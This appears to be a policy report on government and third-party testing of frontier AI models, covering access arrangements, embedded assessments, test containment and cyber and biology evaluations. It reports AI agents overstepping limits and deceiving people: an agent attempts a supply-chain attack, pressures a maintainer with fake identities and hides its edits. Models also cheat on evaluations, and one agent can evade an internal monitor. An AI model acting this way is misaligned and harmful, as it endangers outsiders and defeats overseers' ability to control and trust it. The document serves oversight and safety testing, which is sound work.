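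The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. Chris Fall became its director that spring after his predecessor had reportedly lasted four days. By August, the head of the centre had resigned after three months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Companies may be handing over their models as promised, but the public currently learns very little as a result.

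### The voluntary framework for cyber tests

The executive order of June 2026 created another route, limited to models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

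The American framework offers at most 30 days of testing, or about 21 working days. That is close to the minimum of 20 working days that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the EU's AI law, treats as appropriate for most evaluations. The American period ends earlier, though, because a developer may share a model with trusted partners well before it goes on public sale.

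The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reports that officials finished the framework by their August deadline, after talks with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not publish it, and they classified the benchmarks and thresholds. An official would not say how the government would disclose results, which metrics it would use or when the tests would begin. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later confirmed that the framework was still secret.

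States have good reason to keep the hacking tasks secret, and publishing them would also let developers train their models to pass. The case for keeping the terms of access secret seems weaker. Unless the terms are published, outsiders can't tell whether testers get 30 days with a model without safeguards or an afternoon with the finished product.

### How voluntary access fails

Developers can decline to give governments access to their models. In the spring of 2024, the House of Commons science and technology committee found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused and to publish the company's reasons. A Politico investigation, summarised by the AI Safety Newsletter, found that only Google DeepMind had given AISI early access, while OpenAI, Anthropic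 and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without giving AISI any time to test it. Its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

The committee considered these refusals a breach of the Bletchley agreement, but the government was relying on a promise that nobody had written down precisely enough for a refusal to count as a breach.

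Access then improved without a new law. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024, including one from OpenAI. We can't tell how many important models it missed. In January 2026, an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

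A developer that has shared one model with AISI may still withhold the next. Anthropic gave AISI an early version of Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026, but released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, according to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations got access, and Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision. It may have been a one-off, since AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time. Later in September, though, the White House wanted to review new American models before AISI did, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course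 on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that it had dropped this request by October.

Even when a developer agrees to give access, it may allow very little time. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a quarter of the period in the EU code. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have and find the obvious problems. They usually can't build a new test for an unfamiliar ability or repair one that fails for technical reasons, so a dangerous skill may go undetected. If testing takes longer, the developer may change the model before the results are in, as can also happen when testers are given a checkpoint.

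The company being examined also sets many of the terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but they also approved which non-public information METR could disclose. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they could not query the model involved, and OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from their report.

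Voluntary access also puts the burden on cautious developers, which risk bad publicity and legal trouble when they let testers examine their models, while reckless developers can avoid both by refusing. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos decision that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing.

### What governments gain by asking

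Voluntary access is quick to arrange. The first American agreements came nine months after the Bletchley summit, whereas Britain still has no frontier AI law. Supporters of the American cyber framework likewise argue that a voluntary scheme now is better than a compulsory one years late.

Companies may also be more open when they don't expect a penalty. The four developers in METR's exercise described how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast their research was moving. If the law required them to answer, a developer's lawyers would probably check every answer and supply only what was required.

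Testers also need the developer's technical help. When METR and Redwood Research analysed data from OpenAI, they had to ask how the company had put it together, and then requested a fuller set of transcripts. An official with a legal order can demand transcripts, but would find it harder to compel an engineer to volunteer that they are incomplete.

These are good reasons for a government to begin with voluntary agreements, but weaker reasons to rely on them permanently, because a government can hold legal powers and still cooperate with developers. Bank supervisors, for example, can demand records and still talk to the bank's staff every day. Governments will need a reserve legal power mainly for developers that refuse access.

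### Embedded assessments

The embedded assessments that GovAI recommends would give evaluators the most access to records and staff. Evaluators would normally work in the developer's offices, on a par with its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as intended. Similarly, at least two resident inspectors work at each American nuclear power plant, and federal supervisors are permanently on site at the largest banks. Those inspectors and supervisors work for the government, however, while the evaluators at AI companies have so far come from private organisations at the companies' invitation.

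METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. An agent could change a single setting to make its activity appear to come from another source, and the monitor would then ignore it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found that the monitor missed the work of subagents, which are agents that other agents call on for help. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours. Querying a model from outside the company would not have exposed either problem.

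The OpenAI investigation that summer took six days on site instead of the planned two. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, far too many to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. That analysis cost roughly $400,000.

Since then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also committed to employee-like access. GovAI sets out seven questions that a company and its evaluators would have to settle:

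| Question | Main options | GovAI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with a stated reason for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
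| When do assessments take place? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after set events, unannounced | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
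| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, a government body | The safety employee, then the board, and in time a government body |

Developers worry most about losing their secrets, because evaluators working on site will overhear conversations and learn methods that a rival would pay for. Remedies used in other industries include company-owned devices, limits on what leaves the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Long stays also create a risk that evaluators grow too friendly with the people they assess. GovAI suggests rotating evaluators or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. Both measures would require more evaluators, who are already scarce.

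The reporting recommendations would take away much of the control companies have had so far. The developer would see each report before publication and could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The company would then publish its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for those it rejects. GovAI also considers, but recommends against, an exit clause that would let a developer block publication. Such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but the public would lose the reports it most needs to see.

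GovAI proposes making a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, because that employee might lack the authority to order an expensive fix or have reasons to play the problem down. A government body would hear of a problem only if it was particularly serious and these internal routes had failed. GovAI treats government reporting as an extension of its basic scheme and accepts that it may be hard to establish while participation is voluntary.

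That seems too slow for the most serious cases. An escaped agent may harm outsiders, as happened with Hugging Face, and a developer's board is not accountable to them. If evaluators find that agents can leave a test environment unnoticed, a government institute should hear about it at the same time as the board.

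## Building a secure test environment

Testers who work with a powerful model, often with its safeguards turned off, need a safe place to run it. The site has to keep the model from acting on anything outside the test, prevent theft of its weights, and keep the test material secret.

These aims conflict. Detailed logs help with containment because they let staff see what an agent has done, but they also record the secret questions and the model's dangerous answers. A developer protects its weights best by keeping them on its own servers, but then the government has to send its secret questions there. The questions are safer if the government runs everything in its own building, but then the developer has to hand over a copy of the weights or open a connection to its servers, which an agent might use to escape.

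The right balance between containment and secrecy depends on the test. A written biology exam needs a great deal of secrecy but little containment, because it gives the model no tools. Containment is the first priority when the test involves a hacking agent with its filters off.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test as a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI ran seven models on an existing range and a new one, 122 times in all. The agents worked on virtual machines separated from AISI's other systems, but they had open access to the internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both settings were common among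 evaluators, who wanted to see what a capable attacker could do with a model.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

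The agents started this on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring raised no alert until the morning of 28 July, when it flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, although some of the actions had a limited effect outside the test. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. It said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, which seems right because AISI had investigated itself.

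The agents used internet access that AISI had given them for downloading tools, and did not break out of their virtual machines. Their instructions did not tell them to leave real people alone, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. That error is only part of the explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real. It admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and was too slow to reconsider.

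AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them:

1. **Internet access.** AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and would now build them into its cyber ranges. Staff would have to justify giving an agent internet access, which had previously been the default.
2. **Live monitoring.** A new system would watch each evaluation as it ran and flag or block actions outside its scope.
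3. **Test design.** Designers would assume that a capable model might exceed its task, and limit in advance how far it could go. They would also check that the intended solution worked.

By 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, AISI had made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations. For most of those nine weeks, it could not run its most dangerous cyber tests on new models, which shows that weak containment can disrupt a testing body's work even when nobody gets hurt.

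### The layers of containment

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, recommends several overlapping layers of control for AI agents (ASD, 2026), so that a single failure does not necessarily let an agent escape. In its later guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, the agency tells testers to begin with threat modelling, working out how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and network connection before giving it any of them.

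An isolated network is the strongest layer, because an agent can't attack a computer it can't reach. But staff can be wrong about whether a network is isolated, as several of the 2026 company incidents showed. Before each series of runs, a site should therefore check its isolation from the inside and try to break it. In March 2026 AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can get out of a sandbox, the sealed environment they run in. In July AISI used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform.

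Simulated targets take the place of real companies and websites, but a made-up name may belong to somebody. OpenAI reported that in a test at the private evaluator Irregular, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model attacked the real one because the environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Simulation can also replace the people an agent might try to deceive. It also lets evaluators measure a model's tendency to carry out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, without putting a real project at risk. The Mythos 5 agent had tried such an attack on the live internet. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

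Agents often need passwords or access keys for their tasks. The Australian guidance recommends giving them few permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. If a key works only on one simulated server and expires when the run ends, an agent that misuses it can't do much damage.

Live monitoring is meant to catch behaviour that the designers of the other limits did not anticipate. Nobody can read thousands of actions as they happen, so evaluators commonly use a second language model to review the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI adds that evaluators do not understand the limits of many monitoring techniques well. A site would therefore be unwise to open its network just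 because it has a monitor.

Finally, operators need a way to stop a run and practice in using it. Under the Australian guidance, operators should test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure they can isolate systems. AISI's staff managed this within an hour, but an agent can send many messages in that time. A monitor that automatically blocks suspicious actions is faster than one that alerts a person, but it will sometimes interrupt a legitimate test.

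### How small risks add up

Testing bodies run the same tests thousands of times, so even a rare failure is likely to happen at least once. If the chance that a model acts outside the test environment is *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose the probability *p* that a run includes an outside action is 1 in 1,000, and a testing body makes 5,000 runs in a year. The testers should expect about five such runs, and the chance of at least one is about 99% (1 − 0.999^5,000). If *p* is 1 in 100,000, that chance falls to about 5%.

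Layers can produce an improvement of that size. Suppose an agent tries to act outside the test in 1 of every 1,000 runs. The network controls stop nine out of ten attempts, and the live monitor stops nine out of ten of the rest. Only 1 run in 100,000 then results in an action outside the test. This works only if the two layers fail independently. If one mistaken setting opens the network and also disconnects the monitor, the rate returns to 1 in 1,000.

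Such a low rate is also very hard to confirm by experience. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, a site would need about 300,000 runs in a row without an outside action. A testing body can't wait for that, so it has to inspect each layer separately and attack it deliberately.

AISI's actual figures were much higher than either of these rates. Mythos 5 agents acted outside the test in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. We shouldn't use these figures to predict what will happen elsewhere, because the agents had open internet access and some of the tasks were faulty. The runs were also not independent, since later agents used what an earlier one had left behind. Such contact makes the simple formula unreliable and is a good reason to keep simultaneous runs apart.

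### What a sealed test can miss

AISI had good reason to give its agents internet access, because a real attacker can download tools, read manuals and look up newly published security flaws. If a model fails a test without that access, it may lack the skill, or it may only lack a program that anyone could easily download.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a test result as a lower bound on a model's ability, and notes that we can't be sure how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. Sealing the test environment lowers that bound. Suppose a model completes 7 of 20 hacking tasks in a sealed environment and 12 with ordinary online tools, and the government requires extra security for any model that completes 10. Under the sealed test, this model would not get the extra security. Overly strict containment can therefore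 be dangerous, because officials may under-protect a model whose abilities they have underestimated.

Testers can recover much of the lost realism without the live internet. AISI's agents had internet access mainly to download tools, so testers can instead keep local copies of common software and documentation. They can also allow connections to a short list of approved addresses and record all traffic. The copies will go out of date and omit things a determined attacker would find, and an artificial network may make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Even so, these drawbacks seem acceptable for most runs.

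For the rest, a site can limit live access. Fifty runs on the open internet, at a 1 in 1,000 risk each, carry about a 5% chance of at least one outside action. The chance is the same for 5,000 runs at 1 in 100,000, so cutting the number of exposed runs a hundredfold helps as much as making each run a hundred times safer. Testers could do thousands of sealed runs and then fifty live ones, with a person watching each, to see how much the sealed score understates the model's ability. With only fifty runs, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal only a large gap between the sealed and live scores.

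Some live tests should not be run. For example, an evaluator testing whether an agent can deceive people needs consenting volunteers or simulated people, because the public has not agreed to take part.

### Protecting the weights and the questions

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the most detailed public account of how outside testing could expose a developer's secrets. It comes from a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. The report covers private evaluators of closed models, but most of its advice also applies to government testers. It deals much more fully with the developer's secrets than with the state's.

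The report identifies seven security risks. Someone could steal the model, or learn enough about its design and training to build a similar one. An intruder could tamper with the model, for example by adding a backdoor, or find ways past its safeguards. Staff could expose sensitive information by accident. Someone could steal a tester's login details, and access could stay open after the test ends.

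Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each kind of access adds to these risks. They rate the ability to alter a model as the most dangerous, with high ratings for tampering, getting past safeguards, lingering access and use of the model as a weapon. Access to read the weights is rated high for theft and accidental exposure. Ordinary queries are among the safest kinds of access, but even they carry some risk of theft. In 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used large-scale automated querying of OpenAI's models to build its own. The ratings are the taskforce's judgement, informed by research and reported incidents. They are useful for deciding what to protect first, but they don't measure how likely a theft is.

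Most of the report's real-world cases did not involve evaluators. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The lesson is not to send testers a copy if they can do their work without one, and the report's suggested controls mostly follow this logic. Testers can work with the weights inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that shields its contents from the rest of the machine, or in an environment that doesn't allow them to export files. Other controls include hardware security keys, recorded sessions and login details that expire automatically, even if everyone has forgotten that a tester's account exists.

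Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control and split most of the procedural and contractual ones between the developer and the evaluator. This is reasonable when a small private group visits a large company, but it would not suit a government that brings classified questions, because the company would run all the technical systems that keep them secret. A government needs its own technical controls, such as encrypted storage for its tasks and a way to confirm that nobody has kept a copy.

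The model under test can also expose the tester's secrets. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An agent with internet access could have sent this information out. Test machines should therefore hold no staff names, old logs or files from other tests.

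The RUSI report recommends screening evaluators and setting their level of access according to their clearance or the scope of their work. Screening helps keep out spies and thieves but does much less to prevent honest mistakes, such as misconfiguring a server, so staff also need training and a second person to check important settings.

At a classified site, everyone has a security clearance and the network is separate from ordinary networks. This suits tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. But the developer's engineers may not have clearance, so they can't help when a test breaks or see exactly which tasks their model completed. They may then struggle to fix the problem the test found. The American testing centre's agreements allow for classified testing, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what evaluation standards the centre would use.

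A developer could cite any of these risks as a reason to refuse access. The summary of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends first that security concerns not impede evaluations critical to safety. A developer that objects to one kind of access should have to name the specific risk and offer a safer way to answer the same question.

### Choosing a site

Governments can test at the developer's site, at their own, or at one run by a neutral third party.

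| Site | Who holds the weights | Who must trust whom |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's | The developer | The government trusts the developer to supply the right model and not to copy the questions |
| Government's | The government, if it receives a copy; otherwise the developer, through a remote connection | The developer trusts the government to guard its model and use it only for testing |
| Neutral third party's | The operator, if it receives a copy; otherwise the developer, through a remote connection | Both trust the operator, and the operator trusts both to describe the model and the tests accurately |

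The developer's site is the natural place for testers to examine a model's internal workings, because the weights don't have to move and the engineers who know the model are nearby. But the company controls the computers, so it could record the test questions or supply a slightly different model from the one it plans to use. Government testers can reduce the risk of a swapped model by taking a digital fingerprint of the model file and later comparing it with that of the released version. They would also depend on the developer's containment, which failed badly at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

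At a government site, the state keeps control of its test questions and containment, but the developer has to trust officials with its most valuable asset, the model weights. Every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target, so the government's security has to be at least as good as the company's. Britain has a further reason to be careful. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on developers' goodwill. One leak from its building might persuade several developers to stop cooperating.

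A neutral site could make sense when neither side trusts the other. A specialist operator could also build one very good facility for many developers and governments, which might otherwise each build a mediocre one. However, a shared site concentrates the risk. According to the advisory firm Sibenco, incidents involving models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all arose in the environment of the same outside tester, Irregular. If a shared site also held the weights of several companies, it would be a very attractive target for a hostile state. Both sides would need the right to inspect it, and a contract should settle in advance who pays for any damage.

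It is often best to divide the work between the developer and the government. The developer keeps the model and its weights on its own servers. The government runs the tasks, tools and simulated networks at its own site, which gives it control over containment, and sends the model only the text it needs to respond to. The test questions pass through the company's computers, so this arrangement is unsuitable for the most secret material unless the developer can process the questions without being able to read them. The controls in the RUSI report include confidential inference systems, which are designed for this kind of private processing.

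Secure testing is hardest when testers want to train a model further on classified data to find out what a hostile state could make it do. The weights and the classified data then have to be on the same machine, and the trained copy would be more dangerous than either. This is the strongest reason to move the weights to a classified government site, with a fixed date for destroying the copy and a representative of the developer there to observe.

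## Running the tests and reading the results

A worry such as "this model could help hackers" is too vague to test, so testers have to turn it into tasks that a model either completes or doesn't, and work out what the scores mean. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, is a good test to follow from start to finish because AISI has explained most of its methods.

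### From a harm to a set of tasks

Testing begins with risk modelling, which traces the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to real harm. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the harm modelled was an attack on a company's computer network. An intruder has to explore the network, find weaknesses, exploit them and move from machine to machine until they control the whole network. A model that can do only some of these steps needs a skilled person for the rest, so testers want to know how well it does each step and whether it can do them all in a row.

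The risk model also determines what kind of attacker testers imitate. If the worry is an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should sound inexperienced, according to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, and testers could take them from recorded conversations with such users. In April, AISI imitated an attacker who already had access to the network and told the model to attack it.

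AISI tests single skills with "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Its suite has 96 of these, covering areas such as web attacks and cryptography. The spread is important because a model can be strong in one kind of hacking and weak in another. For comparisons over time, AISI uses a subset of 70 tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI, groups these by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight are for experts with more than ten.

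AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The range in the April test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers record how many steps the model completes, so they can measure its progress even if it doesn't finish the attack.

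### Getting the model's best performance

A weak result is informative only if the testers put enough effort into elicitation. But elicitation can also inflate a score if testers tune their methods on the same tasks they score. AISI therefore keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

Testers also have to decide how long the model can work. They usually set a limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. AISI expects that the model would have done better with more tokens.

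In a larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of such limits. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt, roughly ten to a thousand times the usual allowance, on tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models could also summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up, and submit answers repeatedly. Larger budgets improved scores substantially on several tests, and earlier AISI data on hacking showed the same pattern. Newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets and solved harder tasks there. A fixed limit may therefore understate ability most in the newest models, which are the ones governments most want to measure.

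In some of these experiments, the model got automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct. That would be unrealistic in medicine, but a hacker usually finds out whether a break-in has worked.

AISI sometimes sets a low token limit on purpose. Its long-running measure of progress in hacking allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says this understates what models can do, but without the limit the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate the trend. Comparing two scores can therefore mislead if the models had different token limits.

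### Comparing the model with people

AISI timed human experts on over a third of its capture-the-flag tasks and used expert estimates of how long the others take. It can then express a model's ability as a "time horizon", the length of task, in expert working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can't say by how much, because only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

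Testers can use an expert baseline to assess a model that carries out an attack alone, but they need an uplift study to find out whether a model helps beginners.

### Testing the safeguards and checking for cheats

The April results describe what Mythos Preview could do when AISI directed it to attack, so they don't show what an ordinary customer could get from it. To find that out, testers have to turn the safeguards on and try to get past them. Getting past strong safeguards can take experts weeks, but those on some open-weight models are easy to bypass. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for instance, occasionally refused a hacking task, and AISI got past the refusals just by repeating the request a few times.

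Testers also have to check that the model didn't cheat to get its score. AISI counts a model as cheating when it takes a shortcut to the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined for cheating sometimes tried to cheat. Models looked up solutions online, attacked the computer they were running on or probed the scoring software for the answer. In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

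Asking a model about cheating afterwards is an unreliable way to detect it. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often their written reasoning had not mentioned it. AISI therefore uses a second model to flag suspicious runs, and people read the transcripts before it publishes a result. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. However, cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol significantly affected METR's evaluation of that model.

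After its incident in July, AISI searched about 40,000 old transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour it had overlooked, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Writing the report

AISI drafts much of its report before it receives the model. The draft sets out the risk model, the tasks, the human baselines, the scoring and the kinds of claims AISI expects to make. This "preregistration" saves time later and makes it harder for testers to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

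In 2024 AISI described three tiers of testing that it was piloting. The first tier is automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results suggest a worrying increase in ability, staff spend another week or two on hands-on elicitation and new attacks. A large increase leads to full expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several more weeks. AISI doesn't yet know how often the quick tests miss a danger that the slower ones would find. When a developer allows less than a week, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, testers are unlikely to get past the first tier.

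### What the cyber tests found

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. According to AISI, they published results from joint pre-release tests of two models that year, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. These tests were important as the first of their kind, but they are of little use for judging current models. In early 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

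By April 2026 Mythos Preview was completing 73% of expert-level tasks. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it access. AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended networks, because the range had no defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms.

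In July, AISI and the American centre, then still called CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, was about to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results on The Last Ones for Kimi K3 and the leading US models. The table sets them beside the results that AISI had published in April for two Anthropic models:

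| Model | Attempts that finished the range | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| The leading US models in July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, by asking it to build working attacks. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The institutes called the assessment preliminary, partly because technical limits on how they could run the model restricted them to a few of their tests.

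The newest result, from 1 December, is on Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route to a successful attack. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of those OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the public versions might not solve it. GPT-6 Astra also outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in a private test. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study done with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, though neither solved any in the hardest group.

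The Last Ones went from unsolved to fairly routine in about three months, and the next range was solved by the end of the year. A testing body has to keep building harder tests, or it will soon be unable to tell the most capable models apart.

### A biological test

The same steps apply in biology, but testers can't carry out the harmful act itself. For example, a model might help a beginner produce a dangerous virus. One stage of that process is "viral rescue", in which a researcher recovers infectious virus from genetic material. Testers have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous parts, then show that success with the substitute is a good guide to success with the real thing.

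Testers can start with written questions or simulated laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulation. Simulation is cheap and safe, but it leaves out the manual skill that real experiments require. To find out whether a model's advice helps a person carry out those experiments, researchers need an uplift study in a real laboratory.

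The research group Active Site ran such a study in 2025, and the models did not help novices as much as people had feared. One explanation was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire only by doing it. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 give better advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). If tacit knowledge had been the only obstacle, the reassuring result might have held for years, but developers are already fixing the incorrect advice, so it may not hold for long.

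Governments publish less detail about biology than about hacking. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models that work with proteins was an effective safeguard and left their other abilities largely intact. However, the safeguard might not survive further training by whoever downloads the model.

For closed models, the evaluator Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt at an attack gets past the safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts that chance at 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on biological weapons. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt were independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 47% of the time (1 − 0.938¹⁰). In practice the attempts are not fully independent, and a developer may ban the user before one succeeds.

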